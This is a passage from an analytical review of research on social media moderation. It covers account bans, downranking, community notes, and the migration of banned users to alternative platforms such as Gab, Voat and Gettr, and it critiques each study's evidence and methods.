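The exception to the growth was the community most likely to attract Twitter's attention. It contained prominent US sceptics, including half of the "Disinformation Dozen", a group of accounts that campaigners had publicly asked platforms to ban. Its share of vaccine tweets was below the projection in both phases, while the communities of Canadian sceptics and sceptical doctors grew far beyond their projections.

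The team's results for the January bans show a similar contrast. They are odds ratios, which compare the odds that a tweet came from a community with the odds that the earlier trend predicted. In the weeks after the bans, the ratio was 0.14 for the community that included Trump's account and 3.58 for a community of right-wing influencers. If the trend had predicted that a community would post 5% of vaccine tweets, for example, a ratio of 0.14 would mean it posted about 0.7%, and a ratio of 3.58 would mean about 16%.

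The 3.58 comes from the "five strikes" phase, though, so it covers almost 21 months, while the 0.14 covers seven weeks. In the later phase, the figure for Trump's community was 0.36. The gap between the two communities was still wide, but the targeted one had recovered part of its share even before Twitter reinstated Trump in November 2022.

The shrinking of Trump's community doesn't fully explain the influencers' rise. When one group posts less, every other group's share goes up automatically, but even if Trump's community had produced a fifth of all vaccine tweets and then stopped posting, the others' shares would have grown by only a quarter.

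### A rising share and a rising number

The increase from 25% to 60% is harder to interpret, because it could have happened without any increase in sceptical tweets. Suppose there were 1,000 vaccine tweets a day, 250 of them from sceptical communities. If the sceptics kept posting 250 and tweets from everyone else fell from 750 to 167, the sceptics' share would be 60%. Twitter could also have cut sceptical tweets in half, to 125, and seen the same rise if tweets from everyone else had fallen to 83.

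Those drops are large but not absurd. Early in 2021, health agencies, newspapers and ordinary people had a lot to post about appointments and new vaccines. By the end of 2022, most of them had much less reason to mention vaccines, while committed opponents of vaccination still cared about the subject.

Pierri and colleagues provide a partial check because they counted links as well as measuring shares. During 2021, the daily number of vaccine tweets linking to low-credibility outlets rose, while the number linking to mainstream outlets fell. (The text calls this "prevalence", but the chart is labelled as a daily number.) So the growing low-credibility share that year probably reflected both more questionable material and less of everything else. This check is not available for 2022, when interest in vaccines may have fallen further.

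Pierri's count also can't show what the January bans did, because it starts only four days before them. It does show that low-credibility links about vaccines increased during a year when Twitter was banning people for vaccine misinformation. The team read 50 of these links and classed 38 as misinformation, so the increase is unlikely to be mainly harmless stories from unreliable outlets.

The virality result doesn't have the problem that shares do, because it measures retweets of each post relative to the author's followers. But this average can rise when casual participants lose interest and those who remain are keen to retweet one another, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean that more people saw the posts.

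Another difficulty is that Broniatowski and colleagues based their projections on tweets from before 20 December 2020, when hardly anyone had received a COVID-19 vaccine, but the projections cover a later period of mass vaccination and arguments over mandates. They consider it implausible that an outside event hid any benefits of the policy. Such an event would have had to coincide with the policy, affect mainly the sceptics, last for many months and outweigh those benefits.

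The vaccination campaign could meet most of those conditions. Mandates gave sceptics something new to oppose for months, while successful vaccination left health agencies with less to announce. The timing also did not have to be exact, because the estimate for the "five strikes" phase is an average over nearly 21 months.

The paper describes its results only as associations in some places, but elsewhere it says that deplatforming "appears to be counterproductive", which goes further than the data allow. The study is good evidence that Twitter's policy did not stop sceptics from gaining ground in the vaccine debate, but much weaker evidence that they would have gained less if Twitter had done nothing.

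### Ways around a removal

Broniatowski attributes the failure to Twitter's design, which made removals easy to get around. Anyone on Twitter could follow or retweet anyone else, so a claim could reach the same reader by many routes. If Twitter banned a well-known sceptic, a reader could still get the claim from a right-wing commentator's retweet of a doctor in Canada. The team calls a platform "flexible" when users can easily find new routes.

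On this theory, moderation should work best on a site like Reddit, which is structured like a tree. Posts belong to separate forums, and closing a forum cuts off everything in it. Facebook should fall in between. Its pages can run discussion groups, and posts from both appear in users' news feeds. People therefore have several routes to the same material, but the company also has some hierarchy to control.

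*The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same lead author, followed 216 public Facebook pages and 100 public groups about vaccines from November 2019 to February 2022. After Facebook began a series of removals in November 2020, posts on anti-vaccine pages fell to 49% of the number predicted from the earlier trend, and posts in anti-vaccine groups fell to 32%.

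Engagement (likes, comments, shares and other reactions) did not fall with them. It did not clearly change on the pages, and in the groups it was 33% above the trend, although engagement in pro-vaccine groups may have risen too. The groups had about a third of the expected posts, so each remaining post must have drawn roughly four times as much engagement as predicted. The team's computer simulation fitted the data best under the assumption that removals had moved people's demand to the remaining pages and groups instead of reducing it.

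This is better evidence of routing around than the Twitter result, because it uses numbers of posts and reactions, so a fall in other people's posting can't produce it. The conclusion also depends on which outcome is measured, since counting only posts would have made Facebook's policy look like a success.

The theory's ranking of platforms is less well supported. Twitter looks worse than Facebook in these two studies, as predicted, but one study measured shares of tweets and the other measured numbers of posts. The sites also differed in their users and in how strictly they enforced their rules. With three platforms and so many differences among them, the ranking could be right by chance.

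Earlier bans on Twitter are at least consistent with the idea. *Characterizing Online Engagement with Disinformation and Conspiracies* (2021) examined a 2020 purge in which Twitter removed more than 7,000 QAnon accounts and restricted QAnon terms. Tweets with QAnon keywords dropped sharply, but the total number of tweets from the QAnon accounts in the study did not show a similar drop. New accounts produced less than 3% of those tweets, so the users who remained were mostly keeping their existing accounts and using fewer of the restricted terms. Zhong and Zhang found in *Subdued but Unbroken* that followers of the Proud Boys, a far-right group that Twitter banned in August 2018, largely stayed connected as a network.

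All of this is consistent with the fall in January 2021. Readers need time to find new accounts to follow, and those accounts need time to build an audience, so a sudden ban could cut circulation for some weeks even on a network where people eventually get around it.

### Partisan news after the bans

Buntain and Snegovaya measured partisanship instead of misinformation. They scored each news site from liberal to conservative and averaged the scores of the sites a person linked to each day. On average, these scores matched the politics people reported in the survey. The study defined extremity as distance from the centre in either direction, so a liberal who switched from the Washington Post to HuffPost would count as more extreme without sharing anything false.

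To account for the news events of January 2021, one study paired each of 762 Twitter users with a Reddit account that had shared news with a similar slant during 2020. Reddit users experienced the same riot but, according to the study, no comparable purge. After 8 January, the Twitter users moved away from the centre by about the distance between the Washington Post and HuffPost, and the gap between liberals and conservatives widened. The Twitter users then drifted back towards the centre over the rest of 2021. The Reddit accounts immediately became less extreme and showed no significant change in trend afterwards.

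The initial jump may be smaller than it sounds. In the paper's equation, the estimated change on a given day is 0.0311 minus 0.0302 times the time since January 2020. The paper defines that time in days, but coefficients of this size make sense only with a longer unit. If the unit is a year, the change on 8 January 2021 is 0.0311 − 0.0302 × 1.02, which is almost zero. If it is the whole two-year study period, about half the jump remains. The later move towards the centre doesn't depend on the unit.

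Reddit is also an imperfect comparison. The survey respondents' politics predicted what they shared on Twitter but not what their matched Reddit accounts shared. Two accounts can share similar news for a year and still belong to people who would react differently to a ban on Trump. The authors say that readers shouldn't take the results as explicitly causal.

The analysis covers only people who stayed active and shared news both before and after the bans, so the later moderation is not simply a result of extreme users leaving. It also excludes people who left in anger, who may have become more extreme elsewhere.

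### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it measured | Period after the bans | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCabe and colleagues | Links to misinformation sites | About a month | Users who followed no banned account | Fell, including among followers |
| Broniatowski and colleagues | Share and virality of vaccine tweets | Nearly two years | Pro-vaccine communities | Share fell in targeted communities and rose in most others; virality rose even in the targeted ones |
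| Buntain and Snegovaya | Partisan slant of news links | About a year | Matched Reddit accounts | More extreme at first, then more moderate |

One person could have contributed to all three results. A hypothetical Trump supporter spends December 2020 retweeting stories about stolen votes. In mid-January the accounts behind those stories disappear, so he shares fewer such stories and links to more opinion pieces from strongly conservative but fairly reliable newspapers. By the autumn he has lost interest in the election, links to less partisan news, and mostly retweets a doctor who opposes vaccine mandates. His misinformation links fall in January, his news becomes more partisan and then less so, and he adds to the growing share of sceptical vaccine tweets.

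The difference in topic does the most to reconcile McCabe's findings with Broniatowski's. Twitter's January 2021 bans were a response to election claims and political violence, so vaccine tweets are an indirect way to judge them. The "five strikes" policy did target vaccine misinformation, but it began after McCabe's data end. The studies therefore conflict more over whether the gains lasted than over what happened in January 2021, and only Broniatowski's has evidence on misinformation over the longer period.

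A better test would follow McCabe's panel to the end of 2022 and count each person's misinformation links on all topics, so that a change of subject or a fall in other people's posting couldn't distort the result. This would only be possible if someone had kept the tweets. Twitter used to give researchers free access to its data, but according to Northeastern University, access can now cost tens of thousands of dollars a month.

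## Studies of reducing reach without removal

The evidence on reach reduction is better in one respect than the evidence on Twitter's bans, because Meta let researchers run randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Studies of the bans had to try to separate the effects of the bans from those of the Capitol riot.

### How platforms reduce reach

Vincent and colleagues explain in *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites* (2022) that Facebook gives each post a relevance score, and posts with high scores tend to appear near the top of a user's news feed. The company downranks a post by lowering its score. It can do this to every post from a particular group or page, or to every post that links to a particular website.

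*YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) examines a 2019 change in which YouTube left certain videos out of its homepage recommendations and the "Up Next" list beside each video.

A platform can also reduce sharing. If Facebook hides reshared posts, users see what their friends write but not what their friends pass on, so a post is less likely to reach people outside its author's audience. Labels and notes discourage people from sharing a post but still allow it. On X, volunteers propose a "community note" on a misleading post, and other users rate the note. X displays it only if enough people with differing views find it helpful.

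With all of these measures, the platform controls who sees an item after someone has made and posted it, whereas an AI provider that limits a customer's output acts before the item exists.

### Facebook's repeat offenders

Facebook reduces the distribution of groups, pages and websites that repeatedly share false information. A Facebook employee told a journalist that the threshold was two strikes in 90 days. Facebook doesn't publish a list of the accounts it demotes, so Vincent and colleagues searched for groups whose administrators had posted Facebook's notice about reduced distribution. They also used fact-checkers' records to identify 138 public groups that had shared at least two false links within 90 days.

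Engagement per post fell by 16% in the median group that had posted the notice. In the groups from the fact-checkers' records, it was 31% lower while those groups met the two-strike threshold. The drop was larger for websites, whose articles drew 41% less engagement in one set of 275 sites and 47% less in another set of 168.

Downranking is a more likely explanation for this pattern than increased posting. A group that posts more than usual has a higher chance of sharing two false links, and its members' likes are then spread over more posts, so likes per post could fall without downranking. But an earlier study of the same kind found no such drop among groups in 2019 and 2020, before Facebook applied the rule to them. It did find a temporary drop of about 50% for pages, which the rule already covered.

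The total daily engagement of these groups showed no trend during 2021, and Vincent and colleagues take this to suggest that the policy did not reduce the total. But this does not rule out an effect, because Facebook restricted the groups at different times and often only temporarily. The total could stay flat even if each group lost engagement while Facebook was demoting it. Administrators could also cancel a strike by deleting the offending post.

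In a 2020 experiment, researchers gave a random group of Facebook users a chronological feed, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). This suggests that Facebook's usual ranking was already limiting the reach of such content.

### YouTube's recommendations

Buntain and colleagues used an interrupted time series to see whether people on Twitter and Reddit shared fewer links to videos that YouTube had stopped recommending. Their data run from October 2018 to the end of May 2019, and YouTube announced the change on 25 January, midway through that period. YouTube did not identify the videos, so the team used lists that other researchers had compiled.

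One list covered politically extreme channels known as the Alternative Influence Network. In one sample, these channels' share of YouTube's recommendations fell from 7.8% in early February 2019 to 0.4% in the second half of the month, a drop of about 95%. Their share of the YouTube links posted on other sites fell much less over the first few months, by about 5% on Twitter and 19% on Reddit.

Another list contained 6,752 videos that a classifier had labelled as conspiracy content. The model estimated that sharing of these fell by about 0.7% a day after the announcement. The way the list was compiled weakens this evidence. It was drawn from YouTube's most recommended videos, so once YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could enter the list, and links to the listed videos would tend to fall as they aged.

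By contrast, sharing of videos from channels that specialise in conspiracy content rose by about 16% on Reddit and did not clearly rise or fall on Twitter. Buntain and colleagues suggest that the change may have pushed people towards less overtly harmful material from similar sources. Links to mainstream news videos also increased, so the declines were not part of a general fall in news sharing.

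### Notes that arrive late

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on X from March to June 2023. Volunteers had proposed notes for all of the posts, but only 6,757 received one. For each of these, the team built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without notes that matched the post's views, likes, replies and reposts until its note appeared. They estimated the note's effect as the difference between the post and its synthetic control after that point.

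Reposts after the note appeared were 46% lower than expected, but over the post's whole life they were only 12% lower. The ratio of these figures implies that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. Views fell by 13.5% after the note and 5.5% overall, so notes reduced reposts much more than views.

The speed of the note made a large difference:

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts |
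|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Even for the fastest quarter of notes, about half of the reposts came before the note appeared. For the slowest notes, views grew 14% more than expected after the note, perhaps because it drew attention to a post that people had forgotten. Slaughter and colleagues caution that posts with fast and slow notes may differ in other ways, but a note can't prevent reposts that have already happened.

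*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one team that first found Community Notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both results could be right if notes work once they appear but come too late or on too few posts to have much effect across the site.

### A simulation of combined measures

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) simulates different policies, since outsiders can't test them on a live platform. The simulation is fitted to about 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of activity around false or misleading stories about the 2020 US election.

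The model uses ideas from research on superspreaders in epidemics and runs in five-minute steps. At each step, it adds up the followers of everyone who has just posted about a story and takes the logarithm of the total. It adds the result to a running quantity called virality, *v*, which decays as people lose interest or have already seen the story. The expected number of posts in the next step is exp(α + β*v*), where α sets the background level of discussion and β sets how strongly virality drives posting. Those posts reach more followers, which raises virality again.

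The team estimated these quantities for each burst and then reran the burst with different measures in place. Removal stops all further posts after a delay. A "circuit breaker" reduces virality by a fixed percentage, as a platform might by no longer promoting the story. A nudge, such as a prompt to think about accuracy, shrinks everyone's follower count, as if some readers had stopped passing the story on. A ban deletes particular accounts.

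| Measure | Predicted fall in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove every story after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Remove every story after 4 hours | 56% |
| Cut every story's virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45% |
| Nudge that reduces sharing by 10% | 26% |
| Nudge that reduces sharing by 20% | 40% |
| Remove 1,504 accounts that had disappeared by late January 2021 | 30% |
| Ban verified accounts after three misleading stories | 13% |
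| Modest combination | 53% |
| Stronger combination | 63% |

The 30% figure for account removals falls outside its own uncertainty range of 10.2% to 22.7%, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

In the modest combination, the platform slows only 5% of stories, after two hours, and later removes a fifth of those. It also uses the 10% nudge, keeps the existing bans in place, and bans verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers after three misleading stories. Most of the 53% fall must come from the nudge and the bans, since slowing and removal affect so few stories. If the nudge, the existing bans and the three-strikes rule for verified accounts worked independently, they alone would produce a fall of roughly 46% to 55%, depending on which figure for the bans is right. The combination seems to work because several partial measures add up, with little sign that they strengthen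 one another.

The circuit breaker's 10% cut in virality also reduces the expected number of posts by more than 10%, because virality is in the exponent. If α is zero and a story is drawing 1,000 posts every five minutes, the cut lowers the expected number to 1,000^0.9, or about 500. Each later step then starts from fewer posts.

Two trials give little reason to expect that a nudge would reduce misinformation sharing by the assumed 10% across a whole platform. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* reports a trial on 33 million Facebook users. Among those who had shared misinformation the week before, an ad about accuracy reduced the chance of sharing more in the next hour by 2.6%. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025), a video meant to teach Twitter users to resist manipulation made no difference. About 0.47% of their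 tweets with links went to unreliable sites whether or not they had seen the video. Prompts built into the share button might do better than ads.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked that the model could reproduce the tweets they had fitted it to, but this does not test its predictions about new policies. The model covers a single platform and does not include users who take over a banned account's role or repost a removed story as a screenshot. Its estimates of the effects of bans and removals are probably too high if people find ways around them, as Broniatowski and colleagues think they did on Twitter.

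### Exposure and belief

The studies of Facebook's repeat offenders, YouTube's recommendations and notes on X measured engagement, sharing or views, and the simulation counted posts. None measured whether people held fewer false beliefs afterward. Meta's experiments around the 2020 election did survey people about their beliefs and attitudes.

In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly gave some consenting Facebook users a feed without reshared posts for three months. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. The change had no significant effect on polarisation or other political attitudes, and Iyer reports none on how accurate people thought factual claims were. But the users knew less about the news, because hiding reshares had also hidden reliable reporting.

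*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a related experiment with 23,377 users, in which Facebook downranked posts from friends, groups and pages that shared a user's politics. Users saw about a third less from these sources, and less misinformation as a result. Eight measures of political attitudes did not detectably change.

The most direct test, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* by Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, appeared in July 2026. The researchers removed posts by repeat sharers of misinformation from some users' feeds, reducing exposure to them by about 70%. Nearly 16,000 people took part, half of them with the altered feeds, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The researchers tracked ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims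 and the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and detected no effect on any of them, even among people who had seen the most of this material.

This is good evidence that hiding posts from known offenders for three months does little to change what the average user believes. But the change was small. On Facebook it removed about three of the 250 posts a person saw each day, and emergency measures before and after the election had already reduced such content in everyone's feed. The estimates are also less precise for the heaviest consumers, for whom hiding this content might matter most.

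The experiment counted a source as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had flagged it at least twice, so it left out a great deal of misleading content. MIT Sloan describes research on Facebook that found misleading stories from mainstream outlets did more to drive vaccine hesitancy than outright misinformation. According to UTS, unflagged misleading vaccine content had 46 times the total impact of the content fact-checkers flagged. If that is even roughly right, a platform could hide every source known to be untrustworthy and still leave most of the effect on beliefs in place.

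Notes may affect belief more directly, because they give readers a correction instead of hiding the claim. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* cites an experiment in which people who saw notes became better at identifying misleading posts. General ratings of news outlets seem to do less. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* found that such ratings did not reduce misperceptions.

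The Facebook experiments also could not show how authors would respond if a platform hid their posts from everyone, because an author who loses a few thousand readers out of millions probably won't notice. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and gradually change what they post. A permanent, site-wide change could therefore be more effective than a three-month trial on volunteers, though the trials cannot measure the difference.

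### Whether demoted authors leave

Banned authors have to open another account or go elsewhere, while demoted authors keep their accounts and followers and may not know they were demoted, so one would expect fewer demoted authors to leave. There are no good data on this. None of these studies followed demoted authors to other platforms or compared their rate of leaving with that of banned authors.

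The partial evidence suggests that many stay. Groups that had posted Facebook's notice made a median of 14.4 posts a day in the month before and 11.9 in the month after, a drop that could be due to chance. About 10% of their links went to low-credibility sites in both months. But the researchers found these groups through posts complaining about the restriction, so the sample omits any group that left without complaining. What To Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) has a similar problem. It examined 290 Facebook pages that fact-checkers had flagged at least ten times between 2020 and 2025, which excludes any page that left before its tenth flag.

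*Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) indicates that users who receive a note on X keep their followers, so they also seem to have little reason to leave. Some may open a Gab account as well and post the same things in both places. A count of closed accounts would miss these users, although their Gab posts would add to what they posted before.

The evidence about readers is slightly better. Iyer reports that people whose feeds had no reshares did not spend significantly more time on other platforms, while people with chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Readers can therefore move to other platforms when a platform changes what it shows them, even if it hasn't restricted their accounts.

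## Tracing banned users to Gab, Gettr and other platforms

How much moving to other platforms undoes a ban depends on how many users move, how much they post there and how large an audience they keep. Researchers can measure this only if they can identify the same person on both sites. The clearest finding is that banned users lose most of their audience. It is much less certain how many move or whether they post more afterwards.

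### Matching accounts on two sites

Ali, Saeed and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021), started with 29 million posts that 322,397 people had made on Gab between 2016 and 2018. From January 2020, they looked up each person's username on Twitter and Reddit to find suspended accounts. On Twitter, 200,303 of the usernames existed, and Twitter had suspended 20,967 of those accounts. On Reddit, 145,835 existed, and Reddit had suspended 6,308.

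Because two people can choose the same username, especially a common one, the team labelled a sample of account pairs by hand and trained a classifier to predict whether one person ran both accounts. It was right 94.5% of the time. The team found old data for only 4,790 of the suspended Twitter accounts, mostly in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The classifier classified 3,074 of these (64%) as real matches.

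The paper reports 5,216 matches for Reddit, but gives the same number for the suspended accounts whose posts the team could recover. Either the classifier accepted all of these accounts, or the paper gives one count in place of the other. The Reddit results may therefore include more mistaken matches than the 94.5% suggests.

The method also misses anyone who joined Gab under a new name. Ali and colleagues expect people who keep their usernames to be more active than others who moved and to want their old followers back. If so, the sample over-represents the people who tried hardest to rebuild an audience.

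### How many banned users move

Among 1,961 of the matched Twitter users, 58.74% created their Gab account after their last known activity on Twitter. Among 5,216 Reddit users, 75.88% created theirs after their last known activity on Reddit. The others already had a Gab account.

These figures cover only banned users whom the researchers found on Gab, so they don't show what share of all banned users moved there. Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023) misread them in *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming*, writing that most of the suspended accounts created accounts on Gab. Suppose Twitter bans 10,000 people and 500 of them use Gab, 300 of whom joined after the ban. The study would report that 60% joined afterwards. It would also report 60% if 5,000 of the 10,000 used Gab and 3,000 of them had joined after the ban. But the share of banned users who moved because of the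 ban would be at most 3% in the first case and at most 30% in the second.

The figures are also an uncertain measure of timing. The Wayback Machine saves only some pages, so the last tweet it holds may be older than the last one the person wrote. The study would wrongly count someone who joined Gab between those two tweets as having joined after a ban. But the Gab posts end in 2018, so the study misses people who joined Gab after a ban in 2019.

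To estimate the share who move, researchers need to start with the people who were banned. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) did this in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* for two Reddit forums whose members partly moved to Voat, an unmoderated copy of Reddit. Reddit closed FatPeopleHate, whose members mocked overweight people, in June 2015, and GreatAwakening, a QAnon forum, in September 2018. In the six months before each closure, 70,739 people had posted in FatPeopleHate and 24,569 in GreatAwakening.

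The team counted how many more people joined the matching Voat communities in the six months after each ban than would have joined at the earlier rate, and assumed that these extra people came from the closed forums. There were 17,855 for GreatAwakening and 13,342 for FatPeopleHate, which suggests that roughly 73% of GreatAwakening's members and 19% of FatPeopleHate's joined Voat. Using usernames that appeared on both sites, the team estimated that 32% of GreatAwakening's members had joined Voat and left Reddit completely, compared with 4% of FatPeopleHate's.

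The 73% figure is probably too high. GreatAwakening had over 71,000 subscribers, and most hadn't posted in the previous six months. If a silent subscriber joined Voat after the ban, the study would count that person among the arrivals but not among the 24,569 members. Some of the arrivals may never have used the Reddit forum.

The comparison between the forums also has a problem, which Monti and colleagues acknowledge. Voat was tiny in 2015 but already had several QAnon communities by 2018, so GreatAwakening's members had a better place to go. Even so, this is the best available evidence on what share of members move, and a much larger share moved from the forum devoted to a conspiracy theory. Members who had been in the same discussions on GreatAwakening also met again on Voat more often than chance would explain, while FatPeopleHate's members did not.

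Some users move more than once. After Voat shut down in December 2020, roughly half of its QAnon users moved to another site, Poal, according to research cited in *No Easy Way Out* (2023).

### Posting after the move

Ali and colleagues report that people posted more per day on Gab than they had on Twitter or Reddit. The Twitter result is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures, which show that the average user had posted 51,443 times on Twitter and 485 times on Gab. For the average daily rate to be higher on Gab, people would need to have spent more than 100 times as long on Twitter. Twitter was about twelve years old at the end of 2018, so even its earliest users would need to have been on Gab for less than six weeks.

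The paper's test compares whole distributions instead of averages, and a few people who tweeted constantly could have inflated the Twitter average. But the team recovered only about a million tweets from the 4,790 accounts, or roughly 210 each. If it used those tweets to estimate how often people had posted, it missed nearly all of their tweets, and the increase on Gab could come from gaps in the archive. Daily posting also rose among people who had moved from Reddit, though by less, and the Reddit posts came from a different archive.

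Other research suggests that users post less after moving to another platform. Monti and colleagues found that members of both forums generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit. The exception was GreatAwakening members who had left Reddit altogether, who stayed about as active as before. *No Easy Way Out* also cites research showing that members of r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum, posted less on the website they set up after a Reddit ban.

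People often cite evidence from Gettr, a Twitter lookalike that launched in July 2021, for the opposite conclusion. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still used Twitter. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others. The banned users also stayed longer. In January 2022, the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr, attracted many new users, and quit ten days later. Many people then stopped using the site, but banned users who had joined in July 2021 did not leave any faster than before.

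Since both groups posted about similar subjects to the same audience, the loss of Twitter probably explains much of the gap. But we can't tell from this comparison whether banned users posted more than before the ban, because the researchers had no access to their old tweets. The users who kept their Twitter accounts were active there on 69% of days. If the banned users had been equally active on Twitter, their 53% of days on Gettr would be a modest decline.

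This evidence makes an output ratio of around one, or somewhat below, seem more plausible than a large increase. Some people post more after a ban, but there is little good evidence that most do.

### Toxicity and misinformation

Several of these studies measure whether people become more toxic, which mostly means ruder or more abusive, after they move. Ali and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective, an automated tool from Google. They report in their abstract that banned users became more toxic on Gab, but the results for people from Twitter were mixed. About 60% became slightly less toxic, and 20% became much more toxic. These shares come from comparing the spread of scores on the two sites, so they describe the group better than they describe individuals. The increase in toxicity was more widespread among people from Reddit.

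On Voat, the average share of toxic messages also rose, from 21% to 30% for GreatAwakening users and from 29% to 36% for FatPeopleHate users. On Gettr, however, Mekacher and colleagues found hardly any increase in toxicity over time, and no significant difference between banned users and those who still had Twitter accounts. People who used both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with political opponents. Mekacher and colleagues suggest that the change in behaviour may depend more on the new site than on the ban.

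Toxicity is a poor proxy for misinformation, since a polite post with an invented number of vaccine deaths would get a lower score than an accurate post full of insults. None of these studies counted false claims or links to questionable sources before and after the move, so we don't know how much the users' output of misleading content changed.

The nearest evidence compares the topics people posted about on Gettr and Twitter. Among people who used both sites, claims of fraud in the 2020 election, opposition to vaccine mandates and the Russian invasion of Ukraine each took up a larger share of Gettr posts than of tweets. Twitter's moderators were known to target these subjects. The pattern is consistent with people saving their riskier claims for Gettr, though many of the Gettr posts may have been accurate or simply opinion.

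### Audience loss after migration

The people whom Ali and colleagues traced had an average of 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab, a fall of 98%. The Gab accounts were at most about two years old, so some might have gained more followers later. Followers are also only a potential audience. Many of the 7,764 may have stopped using Twitter, while the 167 may have been unusually keen readers. But these problems would have to be enormous to account for such a large difference, especially since the people in the sample had kept their usernames.

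Other cases in the literature review by Buntain and colleagues mostly fit this pattern. Britain First, a far-right group, had 1.8 million followers on Facebook before its ban in March 2018 and about 12,000 on Gab afterwards. A study of more than 10,000 channels removed by YouTube found that similar channels on BitChute, an alternative video site, reached far fewer people. But some far-right commentators built audiences on BitChute about as large as the ones they had lost.

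Counting followers on one new site could still exaggerate the loss, because a banned person might also have a podcast, a Telegram channel and a mailing list. In *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and Cluet-i-Martinell (2025) tried to avoid this problem by measuring public interest in each person through Google searches and Wikipedia page views. They studied 165 bans of 101 influencers between 2016 and 2021. Someone who heard about Alex Jones on any platform and looked him up would add to these totals.

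The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing banned influencers with influencers whom platforms banned later. For example, an influencer banned in mid-2019 could show how attention to one banned in January 2018 might have changed during 2018 without the ban. Attention jumped in the month of the ban, as expected given the news coverage, and then fell. After 12 months, it was an estimated 63% lower on Google than it would have been without the ban (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and 43% lower on Wikipedia (24% to 57%). Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported the same figures in a 2024 version of the paper.

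They argue that the true effect is at least this large, because the scandal behind a ban would tend to increase attention. That is reasonable, but the comparison group could make the estimate too large. Influencers heading for a ban may be getting more famous or more provocative, and if attention to them was rising, the drop in attention to the banned influencers would look larger than it was. The two groups followed similar trends before the bans, which makes a large error less likely.

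The 23 bans involving misinformation or manipulation of the platform reduced attention by a further 60% on Google and 49% on Wikipedia compared with other bans, although the Google estimate could be anywhere from 8% to 82%. Temporary bans did not differ significantly from permanent ones, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two work equally well. In the published version, bans from several platforms also reduced attention further.

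Searches mainly measure curiosity about a person. A fan who already subscribes to Jones's channel doesn't need to look him up, so attention on Google could fall by 63% while most of his regular audience stayed. The study also measures interest in people, and a false claim can keep spreading after interest in the person who started it fades.

### Links back to mainstream platforms

People who move to another platform often tell their old followers where to find them. Buntain and colleagues collected 234,320 public Facebook posts from October 2020 to April 2021 that mentioned Rumble, an alternative video site. Users who wrote about moving there typically explained why and gave a link. Political posts mentioning Rumble peaked at more than 1,100 on 13 January 2021 and fell to about 200 a day by the end of April. On Twitter and Reddit, people shared more links to Gab immediately after the January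 bans.

Such links can sometimes let someone with 167 followers on Gab reach more than 167 people. A friend who still has a Twitter account can bring the claim back to Twitter by posting a link or a screenshot. None of these studies measured how often this happened or how many people saw the reposts.

Many people also use both mainstream and alternative platforms. Among users with the same username on Reddit and Voat, 59% of the GreatAwakening group and 80% of the FatPeopleHate group were still posting elsewhere on Reddit after their forum closed. Because they still had their Reddit accounts, they could repost material from Voat on Reddit themselves.

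Wei and Yang (2025), in *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, studied ordinary users instead of banned ones, using desktop browsing records from 12,400 American Twitter users between 1 January and 18 February 2021. After Twitter banned Trump, visits to a group of 28 alternative sites rose by about 6% and then declined. The estimates suggest that visits were back to their early January level by about mid-February. People who started using these sites more did not generally use Twitter less.

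The response was larger among people who read strongly right-leaning news. Their daily use of alternative social media rose by about 9 percentage points, summed across sites, but their use of alternative news websites, including The Epoch Times and The Gateway Pundit, fell by about 5 points. Perhaps they saw fewer links to those websites on Twitter, which would fit the drop in sharing that McCabe and colleagues found among followers of banned accounts. Interest in the election was also fading, which could be another reason. Visiting Gab more often therefore did not necessarily mean reading more from questionable news sites.

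After Elon Musk bought Twitter and offered an amnesty, about a third of the banned Gettr users in Mekacher's study got their Twitter accounts back. The researchers could no longer get the data to find out whether those users had kept their followers.

### Gab after January 2021

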